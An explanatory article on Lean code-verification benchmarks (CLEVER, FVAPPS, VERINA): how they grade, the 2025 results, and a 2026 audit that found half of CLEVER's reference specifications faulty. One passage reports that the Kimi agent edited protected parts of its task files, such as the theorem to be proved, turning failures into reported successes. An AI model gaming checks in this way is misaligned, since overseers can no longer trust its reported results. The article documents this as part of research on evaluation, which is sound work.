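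In the equivalence proof, f is an arbitrary function, so there is no code to run or simplify. The tactic `constructor` splits the proof into its two directions. The first direction assumes that f meets the reference on all inputs and applies this assumption to x and y, which gives f(x, y) − x − y = 0. `linarith`, a procedure for linear arithmetic, then derives f(x, y) = x + y. The second direction assumes f(x, y) = x + y and substitutes it into the reference. This leaves x + y − x − y = 0, which the simplifier `simp` proves.

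The correctness proof is shorter because it is about one concrete function. It supplies `implementation x y` as the result r, replaces `implementation` with its definition, and arrives at the same identity.

In the original, the equivalence proof has 16 lines and the correctness proof has five. Across the evaluation, successful equivalence proofs averaged 16 to 38 lines, depending on the system, and successful correctness proofs averaged 6 to 14. These averages come from very few proofs, but they fit Thakur and colleagues' explanation that a correctness proof can follow the structure of the code, while an equivalence proof has to work from the two statements alone.

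### Why the reference is the standard for the code

Checking the implementation against the model's own specification would make failures harder to trace, as two small changes to problem 53 show.

Suppose the model writes ≥ instead of = in its specification, so the result only has to be at least x + y. The program x + y + 1 meets this specification, so a grader that used the specification as its standard would accept a wrong program. If the model instead writes f(x, y) = x − y, no correct program for addition can meet the specification, and the grader would reject correct code.

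When the reference specification is the standard, the program x + y + 1 fails because subtracting both inputs from its result leaves 1 instead of 0. The program x + y can pass no matter what the model wrote in step 1. Thakur and colleagues say they chose this design so that the verdict on the implementation would not depend on the model's ability to write specifications.

If the model has proved the two specifications equivalent, the choice makes no difference, because any program that meets one also meets the other. When that proof is missing, the choice still lets the grader provide some information about the code.

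The separation also depends on what the model sees when it writes the code. In the paper's outline, the model works from the English description and its own specification, so a mistake in the specification could still carry over into the implementation. The prompts in the appendix contain the reference specification instead, which prevents this.

A wrong reference can block both halves of the grading, the equivalence proof and the correctness proof. Sosso and colleagues later judged 80 of the 161 references to be faulty.

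### Ten minutes for each problem

Thakur and colleagues gave each system 600 seconds per problem. They chose a time limit over a fixed number of attempts so that they could compare systems that differ in size, speed and the way they call a model. Each system first writes specifications until one compiles, then uses the remaining time to look for an equivalence proof. If it finds one, it writes implementations until one compiles, then uses the rest of the time for the correctness proof. The score is the share of problems solved within the limit.

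Repeated attempts are less of a problem in CLEVER than with an incomplete test suite, which a wrong program can eventually pass. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so extra attempts can help a model prove a true theorem but not a false one.

A different weakness of the procedure is that it never returns to an earlier stage. It keeps the first specification that compiles, even if it is wrong. If that specification is too loose, the equivalence theorem is false, and the system will spend the rest of its ten minutes trying to prove it. The same applies to a wrong implementation that passes the example tests. A person would probably start to doubt the specification after a few failed proofs and rewrite it.

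The outline also can't fully describe how the researchers got their results. It stops when the time for the equivalence proof runs out, so a problem that fails there would never reach the implementation steps. Yet one system proved 14 implementations correct and only two specifications equivalent, so the researchers must have run the implementation half separately as well.

### The 2025 results

Thakur and colleagues tested four language models. In the basic setup, few-shot prompting, each model saw one or two worked examples and then wrote all four pieces. In two further runs, an agent called COPRA handled the proofs. COPRA shows a language model the current goals, the steps taken so far and the latest error message, and the model replies with a single tactic. Lean runs the tactic and the outcome goes into the next prompt, so the model can correct a proof as it goes instead of writing all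 of it in one attempt.

All figures are percentages of the 161 problems, so one problem is 0.6%.

| System | Specification compiled | Specification proved equivalent | Implementation compiled and passed tests | Implementation proved correct | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 0.6 | 68.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 82.6 | 1.2 | 83.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.0 | 0.6 | 65.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
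| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 0.6 | 60.9 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 76.4 | 1.9 | 68.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 81.4 | 1.2 | 65.2 | 8.7 | 0.6 |

These figures are for models from early 2025. The top score on the benchmark's own *CLEVER Leaderboard* is still 1 of 161, but the leaderboard lists only these systems and two others. Sosso and colleagues have since reached 59 with newer models.

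The first column mostly measures how well a model can write Lean. GPT-4o produced a specification that compiled for 136 of the 161 problems. For the other 25, it could not write a well-formed statement in the time allowed. The cause of these failures is clear, because whether a statement is well formed does not depend on what the problem's author meant.

GPT-4o proved only one of those 136 specifications equivalent to the reference. The table doesn't show why the other 135 failed. Some may be wrong. Others may be right, but with an equivalence proof that the model could not find in ten minutes. The English description may also allow two readings, with the model choosing one and the reference the other, or the reference may be faulty. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which includes results from its own runs on CLEVER, similarly warns that a zero in its equivalence scores means that no proof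 was found, and the specifications may still be equivalent. Showing that two specifications differ requires finding a program that satisfies only one of them, such as x + y + 1, which satisfies only the version with ≥.

The two "compiled" columns measure different things, so GPT-4o's 84.5% for specifications and 68.3% for implementations don't show that specifications were easier for it to write. A specification only had to compile, but Thakur and colleagues counted an implementation as compiled only if it also passed example tests taken from HumanEval's descriptions. An implementation could therefore fail because of invalid Lean or a wrong algorithm, and the 68.3% figure doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

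Claude 3.7 with COPRA wrote 105 implementations that compiled and passed the tests, and proved 14 of them correct. The other 91 are right on at least a few inputs, so many of them may be correct programs without a proof. The evidence for this is thin, though. Problem 53 in the *CLEVER* dataset, for example, has only two tests, 2 + 3 and 5 + 7.

Claude 3.7 had 105 passing implementations both with and without COPRA, but it proved 3 of them correct on its own and 14 with COPRA. GPT-4o had 110 in both setups and went from 1 proof to 6. Since the number of passing implementations did not change, weak proof search must have caused at least some of the missing proofs in the setup without COPRA. The time limit probably mattered too. Claude 3.7's three correctness proofs without COPRA took 414 seconds on average, more than two-thirds of the budget, so it may have run out of time on slightly harder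 ones.

The models that were better at writing code that passes tests were not better at proving it correct. Of the four models working without COPRA, o4-mini had the most passing implementations (134) and proved three correct, while DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest (98) and proved nine.

A few of the missing correctness proofs have little to do with the models. One problem is to return the nth prime Fibonacci number. The obvious program, a few lines long, goes through the Fibonacci numbers until it has found n primes. But when Thakur and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime. If only finitely many are, the search would run forever for a large enough n. To prove that it always stops, a model would have to settle an open question in number theory.

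The numbers in the last column are so low mainly because few equivalence proofs succeeded. Claude 3.7 with COPRA proved two specifications equivalent, so it could complete at most two problems, however many implementations it proved correct. Thakur and colleagues offer another explanation, that problems with manageable equivalence proofs tend to have difficult correctness proofs and vice versa. Each system produced only one to three equivalence proofs, which is too few to tell whether this explanation holds.

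### Specifications that give away the program

A correct specification can still be of little use for testing a model. Thakur and colleagues worried that a model might copy its program from the reference specification, in which case the correctness proof would show only that the program matches the text it was copied from.

Thakur and colleagues' first example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One way to specify a function f for it is to state that f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, and f(n + 2) = f(n) + f(n + 1). A model can copy these equations almost directly into a working program, and the proof is then little more than a comparison of the two texts. They call such a specification computable because Lean can evaluate it like a program.

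They use a relation instead. With the names shortened, it reads:

```lean
inductive IsFib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : IsFib 0 0
  | one  : IsFib 1 1
  | step : ∀ n a b, IsFib n a → IsFib (n + 1) b →
      IsFib (n + 2) (a + b)
```

`IsFib n m` means that m is the nth Fibonacci number, and the three rules are the only ways to prove it. The reference requires `IsFib n (f n)` for every n. The relation contains no function that a model could paste into its answer. The last rule still shows how the sequence works, but the model has to write its own program and prove, usually by induction, that the program's outputs follow the rules.

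In a second example, the task is to return true exactly when a list of integers reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. When the specification stated this condition in one line, GPT-4o copied the line as its program, and a short proof by unfolding definitions was enough. After Thakur and colleagues split the condition into four implications, GPT-4o wrote a program that compared the list with its reverse, and its proof failed.

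The change made the task harder, but the failure does not show that the program was wrong. A copied program may be good. A specification that can be run is a problem only in a benchmark meant to measure whether a model can turn a description of the result into a method for computing it.

Some functions can't be fully specified without spelling out how to compute them. One is MD5, a fixed procedure for scrambling data, which the checksum problem that Thakur and colleagues left out asks for. They also did not always apply their rule against specifications that give away the implementation. Problem 48 of the *CLEVER* dataset asks for a function that recognizes palindromes, and the reference specification requires its result to agree with a helper function called `is_palindrome`. That helper is ordinary executable code, so a model could call it or copy its single line and have almost nothing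 left to prove.

### Theorems that a useless program satisfies

A specification can also require too little. Thakur and colleagues illustrate this with FVAPPS, an earlier benchmark of 4,715 programming problems in Lean. Dougherty and Mehta (*Proving the Coding Interview*, 2025) built it by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn problems from coding websites first into tests and then into theorems for a model to prove.

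One of these problems is about an election. Each voter can be bought for a certain number of coins, or will join for free once a certain number of other people have. The program has to find the smallest number of coins that wins everyone's vote. FVAPPS has four theorems about its answer:

- The cost is at least 0.
- The cost is no more than the sum of all the prices.
- If no voter needs anyone else to join first, the cost is 0.
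- For a single voter of this kind with a price of 5, the cost is 0.

Thakur and colleagues point out that a program that always returns 0 satisfies all four theorems, each with a one-line proof. The first theorem holds for any program, because the return type is the natural numbers, which are never negative. But suppose the only voter costs 5 coins, or joins for free after one other person has joined. There is no one else, so the right answer is 5, and none of the four theorems rules out 0.

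Dougherty and Mehta screened the theorems for 1,083 of the problems. For each problem, they took a solution that had passed unit tests and used property-based testing to look for inputs on which it violated a theorem. This can catch a false theorem, because a correct program will violate it on some input, but not a weak theorem, which is true of the correct program and of many wrong ones. They acknowledge that the theorems for a problem may not cover everything a user would want.

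They also asked a person to try the election problem. The person spent ten hours writing a genuine solution, largely because Lean requires proofs that recursive functions terminate, and finished none of the proofs about the solution itself. A grader that counted proved theorems would have given this solution no marks and the always-0 program full marks.

CLEVER requires one theorem that covers the function's whole behavior. Whether a reference achieves this depends on the people who write and review it, and they can easily miss a case, especially when the writer is also trying to disguise the program. The palindrome specification that Thakur and colleagues split into four implications misses one, at least as printed in their paper. The first two clauses require that if the result is true, the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The other two are the contrapositives, requiring the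 result to be false if the list is not a palindrome or its sum is greater than w. Unlike the one-line version, the four clauses don't require the result to be true when both conditions hold, so a program that always returns false satisfies them.

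## The 2026 audit of CLEVER: errors in the reference specifications

CLEVER's grader treats every reference specification as correct, so a fault in a reference can lead to a wrong grade. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had an AI agent attempt all 161 problems and explain its failures. They extended the work to three agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* and concluded that 80 of the references were faulty.

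The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They could compile Lean code, read the error messages and search Lean's mathematics library. A fresh agent made one attempt at each task. Claude and GPT-5.4 had an hour per task, and Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster, had four hours. The 2025 evaluation allowed ten minutes for a whole problem. The median proof attempt took about 7 minutes for Claude, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Kimi.

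### How the agents reported failures

At the end of a task, the agent chose a flag to describe the outcome:

- OK: the file compiles and contains no `sorry`.
- FAIL: the agent did not manage the task.
- ISSUE: the task is impossible because something in it is wrong.
- MISMATCH: the two specifications are not equivalent, but both are valid readings of the English description.

An agent that chose ISSUE or MISMATCH had to support that choice with a rigorous argument, typically a counterexample. The audit then traced each ISSUE to the reference, the generated specification, the implementation or a fixed part of the benchmark. CLEVER's own grader rejects the submission in every case except OK.

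Sosso and colleagues compared Claude's flags with the grader's verdicts and found two disagreements. In one, a faulty test case kept a correct solution from compiling. In the other, Claude had finished the proof but ran out of time before it could report this.

Kimi needed closer supervision because in early runs it often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers therefore added a check that compares the fixed parts of the file with the original, restores them if they differ, and looks for new axioms.

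The auditors also reviewed the diagnoses by hand and submitted the findings to CLEVER's authors, who accepted all of them. Besides the 80 faulty references, the findings include 13 problems with a second defensible reading and four infeasible ones. Two problems are in more than one group, so 66 of the 161 problems have no findings.

Four problems are infeasible, meaning that each has an obstacle in a part of the benchmark that a model can't change. One is the prime Fibonacci problem, which depends on an open question. Another is about Collatz sequences, in which an even number is followed by its half and an odd number n by 3n + 1. Proving its correctness theorem essentially requires proving that every such sequence reaches 1. This is the Collatz conjecture, which was also open at the time of the audit. A third problem relies on a helper function that returns no value for division by zero,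 a case that the rest of the specification does not handle.

The fourth asks for a root of a polynomial, a number at which the polynomial equals zero. The benchmark requires the answer to be a fraction, because Lean can't compute with real numbers in general. But the only real root of x³ + 2 is not a fraction, so no program can return it exactly.

### Valid specifications that the grader rejects

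A generated specification is valid if it is a faithful reading of the English description, and accepted if Lean verifies a proof that it is equivalent to the reference specification. CLEVER uses acceptance to measure validity, which works only if the reference is also valid and follows the same reading of the description.

In Claude's first run, all 161 generated specifications compiled, but only 58 passed the equivalence stage. Claude traced 67 of the 103 failures to faults in the reference specification, nine to faults in its own, one to faults in both, and 22 to a second valid reading of the problem. It ran out of time on the remaining four.

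The researchers then tried to bring Claude's specifications closer to the references. In the second run, they supplied the example tests and guidelines based on how the references were written. In the third, they asked for several specifications of each unresolved problem, one for each reasonable reading. Over the three runs, Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems but had a valid one accepted for only 65.

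Better models can't close this gap, because no valid specification is equivalent to a reference that contradicts the description. A system that wrote only valid specifications could pass the equivalence stage on at most 80 problems, since 80 others have faulty references and one has a faulty helper.

The end-to-end scores differ even more. Under CLEVER's own rule, which requires both proofs, the best system solved 59 of the 161 problems (36.6%). Sosso and colleagues also counted how often a system could write its own specification and a program proved to meet it. The best result was 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%).

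The higher figure relies on checking the system's programs against its own specifications, which CLEVER's rule was meant to prevent. The agents themselves also judged whether those specifications were valid. A more cautious measure uses only the 80 problems whose reference specifications had no faults. Claude wrote an implementation and proved it correct against the reference for 70 of them (87.5%).

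Half the reference specifications were faulty, so many of the equivalence proofs that models failed to find in 2025 were probably impossible, however good the generated specification was. Nobody can tell from the scores how many, because models then were also much weaker at finding proofs.

### "And" in place of "if"

Mistakes in the use of Lean affect 48 of the 80 faulty references, and 34 references misstate the task (two do both). The commonest mistake in the use of Lean, found in 15 references, is confusion between "P and Q" and "if P then Q". Suppose the task is to halve an even number:

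```lean
-- What the author meant
def HalfSpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n % 2 = 0 → 2 * f n = n

-- What the author wrote
def BadHalfSpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n % 2 = 0 ∧ 2 * f n = n
```

The condition `n % 2 = 0` means n is even. For n = 3, the intended version requires nothing of the program, because 3 is odd. The mistaken version requires 3 to be even, which no program can make true. The correctness theorem covers every natural number, so under the mistaken version it is false for every program, including correct ones.

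Problem 49 asks for the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p, which makes sense only if p is positive. Its reference specification includes "p is positive" among the things that must hold instead of making it a precondition, so no program can satisfy the specification when p = 0. The specification for Problem 152, which compares two lists of equal length, makes the same mistake with the equal-length condition.

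The opposite confusion makes a specification too loose. Problem 84 asks for a string of binary digits. Its reference specification constrains the result only if the result consists of binary digits, so a program can satisfy it by returning the word "cat". The 15 also include the palindrome specification that Thakur and colleagues printed as a good example. A program that always returns false satisfies it.

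Another 12 references lack necessary parentheses. Lean parses P ∧ Q → R as (P ∧ Q) → R, so a specification meant as P ∧ (Q → R) is true whenever P is false. In Problem 69, the program should return a certain number from a list, or −1 if there is none, but a program that always returns −1 satisfies the reference because the parentheses are missing.

The full list of faults is longer. Five references have two kinds, so the counts add up to 85.

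| Fault in the reference | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Problem 94 asks for the largest prime in a list, and the reference picks the smallest |
| "And" confused with "if" | 15 | Problem 49, at p = 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Problem 69, satisfied by −1 |
| Missing constraint | 8 | Problem 79 asks for a binary number, and the reference allows other digits inside it |
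| Requirement on inputs that cannot meet it | 7 | Problem 67 requires fruit counts from any string, even one without numbers |
| Arithmetic on natural numbers | 4 | Problem 153 subtracts one count from another, and every negative result becomes 0 |
| Access past the end of a list or string | 4 | Problem 66 requires 0 to equal 65 when the input is empty |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Problem 5 puts a separator after the only element of a list |
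| Other | 10 | Problem 71 allows too small an error for an answer rounded to two decimals |

Lean reported none of these faults because all 80 references are well-formed statements. The colleagues who spent 15 minutes reviewing each reference also missed them. Requiring a correctness proof of one sensible program for each reference would have exposed every reference that no program can satisfy, but CLEVER included Lean implementations for only 43 problems and complete correctness proofs for four.

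### Requests with two readings

A valid specification can fail the equivalence stage even if the reference is valid. Problem 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference ignores order, so for the input [3, −1, 2] it accepts both [3, 2] and [2, 3]. The description doesn't require the original order, though most programmers would probably preserve it. The generated specifications do require it, which makes them stricter than the reference, so one direction of the equivalence theorem is false.

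In Claude's first run, its specification was stricter than the reference in 15 of the 22 mismatches and looser in one. In the other six, each specification allowed some program that the other ruled out. Claude's specifications were more often the stricter ones partly because the references often don't specify what should happen for inputs outside the intended range, while Claude tended to do so. Across all the runs, about half of the differences concerned which inputs to cover and how to treat edge cases, and about a quarter concerned the form of the output, such as its order.

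The reference specification for the polynomial problem accepts an approximate root, with an error of less than one in a million, but neither the description nor its examples mention approximation. Every generated specification required an exact root, and none could be proved equivalent.

Asking for several readings of each problem helped a little. Claude wrote 290 specifications for the 105 problems in its third run, up to four for each. Fifteen of these, covering 11 problems, were proved equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues recommend settling ambiguities before writing a formal specification, either by making the description more precise or by having a model list the possible readings and narrowing them to one. An equivalence proof would then compare two formal versions of the same request.

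### Programs proved correct against faulty references

Trying to prove a program correct can reveal a faulty reference, since a program that does what the description asks should fail against a reference that contradicts it. When the agents tried to prove implementations correct against the reference, each reported a fault in the specification on only about half of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper. Claude did so on 44, GPT-5.4 on 41 and Kimi on 39. None of them reported a fault on any other problem.

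On many of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved it correct against the faulty reference. Claude did this on 34 of the 81 problems, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi on 24. An agent sees the reference when it writes the program, so it can write one that fits. For problem 94, the description asks for the largest prime, but an agent could write a program that picks the smallest and give a valid proof that it meets the reference.

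A fault that makes the reference too weak is especially easy to miss this way, because a correct program may still satisfy it. Claude produced accepted proofs for 13 of the 17 problems whose faults Sosso and colleagues classed as weakening, but for only 21 of the other 64. The classification is rough because they inferred it from the type of fault without examining each reference.

Comparing specifications exposed more faults. GPT-5.4 identified 72 of the 81 while attempting equivalence proofs, and Kimi identified 55. In those attempts, the agent had already written its own specification from the description, which it could compare with the reference. The equivalence stage was therefore unreliable for grading the models but good for finding mistakes in the benchmark.

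### Equivalence between impossible specifications

An accepted equivalence proof does not guarantee a valid specification either. With P for the reference and Q for the generated specification, CLEVER's equivalence theorem is

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

Suppose both specifications are impossible to satisfy, but for unrelated reasons. P demands that f(0) = 0 and f(0) = 1. Q demands that f(5) = 2 and f(5) = 3. In Lean, each demand can apply at the relevant input only:

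```lean
def P (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop :=
  x = 0 → (f x = 0 ∧ f x = 1)

def Q (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop :=
  x = 5 → (f x = 2 ∧ f x = 3)

theorem equivalent : ∀ f : Nat → Nat,
    (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x) := by
  intro f
  constructor
  · intro h
    have h0 := h 0 rfl
    exfalso
    omega
  · intro h
    have h5 := h 5 rfl
    exfalso
    omega
```

Take any program f. If it satisfied P on every input, it would satisfy P at 0, and f(0) would be both 0 and 1. That is impossible, so the left side of the equivalence is false. If f satisfied Q on every input, f(5) would be both 2 and 3, so the right side is false too. Two false statements are logically equivalent, and f was arbitrary, so the theorem holds. In the Lean proof, each half assumes one side, derives the contradiction and concludes the other side from it. (The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which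 is enough because anything follows from a contradiction.)

A pointwise statement, which compares the specifications at each input separately, rejects the pair:

∀f. ∀x. P(f, x) ↔ Q(f, x)

At x = 0, P is false for every f, because f(0) can't have two values. Q is true there, because it constrains f only at 5. The equivalence fails at x = 0, so the pointwise statement is false.

However, the pointwise statement would also reject some good specifications. For example, the equations for the Fibonacci sequence and the relation `IsFib` allow the same function over all inputs. But at the single input 7, a function that always returns 0 satisfies the equation f(7) = f(5) + f(6) and fails the relation, because the seventh Fibonacci number is 13.

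A safer remedy is to keep CLEVER's theorem and also require a program that provably meets the specification. No program meets P or Q, so the pair would fail. CLEVER's end-to-end score already has this protection because it requires a program proved correct against the reference, but the score for specifications alone lacks it.

This happened twice in the audit, both times in Claude's third run. On problem 67, for example, Claude's specification and the reference both required fruit counts from strings that contain none, and Lean accepted the equivalence proof.

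In five other cases, Lean accepted an equivalence proof because the generated specification had the same fault as the reference. Problem 97 asks for the product of the last digits of two integers. The last digit of −12 is 2, but in Lean the remainder of −12 divided by 10 is 8. Neither the reference nor GPT-5.4's specification accounts for this difference. On problem 160, Claude and Kimi both used the benchmark's faulty helper in their specifications.

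### Agreement between the agents

The list of faulty references is based on Claude's runs, so Claude's agreement with it is not independent evidence. The other two agents provide a better test. Of the 81 listed problems, GPT-5.4 reported a fault in the reference on 76 and Kimi on 62, and at least one of them did so on 77. GPT-5.4 also reported faults on eight of the 80 problems not on the list, and Kimi on one.

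Sosso and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of agents with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 on whether a reference is faulty. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 when the agents also had to agree on the other outcomes, such as a second valid reading, a fault in the agent's own specification or a failed proof.

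Much of the disagreement was over whether a reference is wrong or just unusual. Five of GPT-5.4's eight extra reports were on problems listed as having a second defensible reading. Problem 27 asks for a string with upper and lower case swapped, so "Hello" should become "hELLO". The reference requires each output character to have the opposite case but doesn't require it to be the same letter, so it also accepts "xABCD" for "Hello". The audit lists this reference as faulty, although the same paper describes it as an uncommon but defensible reading. Counting it as defensible would leave 79 faulty references.

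The models may also have seen CLEVER in training, since it was public before their release. But memorized references would have made the generated specifications match more often, so memorization could not explain why the agents rejected so many. The researchers also ran GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, on 16 randomly chosen problems. It flagged the reference as faulty on seven of the nine problems that were on the audit's list and on none of the other seven.

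The best evidence for each finding is its counterexample, which a person can check without trusting the agent that found it. CLEVER's developers also had a strong incentive to object to any invalid counterexample. But reviewing the reported faults can only remove false alarms, not find missed errors. The three agents used the same prompts and Lean tools, so they may have overlooked some of the same errors, and the true number could be higher than 80. Earlier work with property-based testing had found only 18 defective problems in CLEVER.

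### Errors in theorem-proving benchmarks

Benchmarks for mathematics have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, whose problems range from school competitions to university textbooks. In all five, the problems are already translated into Lean theorems, and the model only has to prove them.

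The researchers wrote programs that search Lean statements for common mistakes. One checks subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0, and issues a warning unless it can prove that the ordinary result would never be negative. For example, a FormalMath problem contains the expression b² − 4b + 5, which equals 1 for b = 2 but 5 in the Lean version, because 4 − 8 becomes 0 before the 5 is added. Other checks look for division by zero, which also gives 0 in Lean, and for assumptions that contradict each other.

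The programs produced 4,833 findings, but this is not a count of faulty problems. The audit covered 13 published versions of the five benchmarks, seven of them versions of miniF2F, so the same mistake can appear several times. Many findings are only warnings. Of 55 that the researchers labeled by hand, 13 were false alarms.

For 398 of the findings, the programs could certify the fault mechanically, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions are contradictory. About half of these were ProverBench axioms that a model could cite instead of proving anything.

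An early version of CombiBench had a vacuous theorem about an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N places. In the original problem, N is the smallest such number. The Lean version therefore assumed that the sequence does not repeat after any smaller number of places, but it did not exclude 0. Every sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so the assumption can never hold. A model found the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

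Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare English problems with their Lean versions and report errors, without requiring a proof or counterexample. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its reports were right. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 reported 84 faulty references, and 76 of them were on the final list. The models, tasks and ways of counting differ too much for a direct comparison, but requiring an argument for each report probably made the reports in the CLEVER audit more accurate.

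Such faults can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that could not be proved as written. Two specialized proving models had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions. A statement that is weaker than the original problem raises scores instead. When the researchers tested models on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements, the scores fell. Both kinds of error can occur in the same benchmark and may partly cancel out, so the overall score can look plausible even if many of the statements are wrong.

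## What a failed proof shows: VERINA and a repair loop in Rocq

Faulty references made some of CLEVER's proofs impossible, but a proof attempt can also fail when the program and the specification are both right. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to prove that a short function removes every copy of a number from a list. Lean rejected the first 23 attempts, so a grader that stopped there would have failed a correct program. The error message from the 23rd attempt showed that the proof was stuck on a condition, and on the 24th the model added a helper lemma and succeeded.

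When a proof is missing, the fault may lie in the program, the specification or the proof attempt, or the prover may simply have run out of time. The theorem has the form ∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)), and its negation is

∃x, P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x, C(x))

which means that some input x satisfies the precondition P, but the program's output C(x) violates the postcondition Q. A grader can therefore give three grades, each of which needs different evidence.

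| Grade | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Lean accepts a complete proof of the theorem | The program meets the specification on every input that the precondition allows |
| Refuted | A counterexample, or an accepted proof of the negation | The program and the specification disagree |
| Undecided | Neither, within the time allowed | Nothing about the program |

A grader that reports only pass or fail gives refuted and undecided submissions the same mark.

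VERINA is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a theorem stating that the task's reference implementation meets its reference specification. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved 160 of these theorems and refuted 23, which leaves six undecided.

A refutation in Lean shows that a program and its postcondition disagree, but not which one is wrong. In one refuted task, the program returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. The numbers 4 and 1 both appear twice, and the postcondition requires tied numbers to follow their order in the list, so 4 must come before 1, but the program's answer violates this rule. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* first calls the result a bug in the algorithm and later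 a mistake in the postcondition. Choosing between these explanations requires going back to the English description of the task.

### How VERINA grades code and proofs

Each VERINA task has an English description, a reference specification, a reference implementation and a set of tests. A positive test pairs a valid input with a correct output. A negative test contains either an input that the precondition forbids or a wrong output. For example, one task is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. With the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct output in the positive test is [1, 2, 4, 5]. One negative test uses k = 5, which is past the end of the array, and another has the wrong output [1, 2, 4].

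The grader runs generated code on the positive tests. It checks generated proofs with Lean and rejects any that contain a placeholder such as `sorry`. In the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the general-purpose models. With one attempt per task, it scored 72.6% on code but only 4.9% on proofs.

Most of the rejected code did not compile, so it was never tested. For o3, 25.8% of submissions did not compile and only 1.6% failed a test. In one submission that did not compile, o4-mini had chosen a suitable algorithm but called `Int.xor`, a function that does not exist in Lean.

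For the proof task, the models received the reference implementation and specification, so errors in a model's own program could not cause a failure. Ye and colleagues classified the failures of four models that had up to 64 rounds to revise each proof. Gemini 2.5 Flash left goals unproved in 78% of its failures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a placeholder forbidden by the prompt, such as `sorry`, in 49% of its failures. Depending on the model, 13% to 36% of failures came from names of lemmas, tactics or other items that Lean did not recognize.

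None of these categories is evidence against a program or distinguishes a weak attempt from an impossible task. Aristotle's 23 refutations came later, and the error messages from 2025 didn't show which theorems were false.

### Soundness and completeness of a specification

VERINA grades a generated specification by checking whether it accepts the same programs as the reference specification. The generated specification is sound if it rejects every incorrect program, meaning any program that fails the reference, and complete if it accepts every correct one.

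The grader checks the precondition and postcondition separately. With P and Q for the reference and P′ and Q′ for the generated versions, the definitions are:

- P′ is sound if ∀x, P(x) → P′(x).
- P′ is complete if ∀x, P′(x) → P(x).
- Q′ is sound if ∀x, y, P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) → Q(x, y).
- Q′ is complete if ∀x, y, P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → Q′(x, y).

The two-clause specification of `larger` is complete but unsound, because it accepts every right answer but also accepts 5 for the inputs 2 and 3. A specification that required the result to equal a and be at least b would be sound but incomplete. It would accept only right answers, but it would reject 3, the right answer for the same inputs.

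For preconditions the implications are reversed, because a precondition limits the inputs a program must handle. In the removal task, the reference precondition is k < n, where n is the size of the array. The stricter k < n − 1 is unsound because it would accept a program that fails to remove the last element. The looser k < n + 1 is incomplete because it requires a correct result for k = n, where there is no element to remove.

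A specification that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the reference at each input. This pointwise comparison is stricter than CLEVER's.

The grader first has a language model try to prove each relation. If that fails, it checks the relation on the benchmark's tests. Positive tests can show that a precondition is unsound or a postcondition incomplete, and negative tests can show that a precondition is incomplete or a postcondition unsound. Lean can often decide a relation by computation once a test has fixed the input and output. If not, property-based testing tries up to 1,000 generated values for the remaining variables. The result is "holds" if there is a proof, "does not hold" if there is a counterexample, and "might hold" if the relation only passed tests. It is "unknown" if the tests can't handle the statement, such as one about every possible list of integers.

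In 2025 almost all the positive verdicts on specifications came from tests. Ye and colleagues took specifications written by o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had the same two models try to prove them sound and complete. They succeeded for 1.6% to 3.7% of the specifications, while the tests accepted 51.0% of o4-mini's and 41.6% of Claude's. Ye and colleagues then inspected 20 random specifications that passed the tests but lacked a proof, and judged the tests right about all 20. A sample this small is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

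Newer provers can settle most of these comparisons. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) generated a specification for each of 188 VERINA tasks and had Aristotle compare each one with the reference. Aristotle proved 150 (80%) equivalent. The specifications differed from those in the 2025 test, so the increase is not due to the prover alone.

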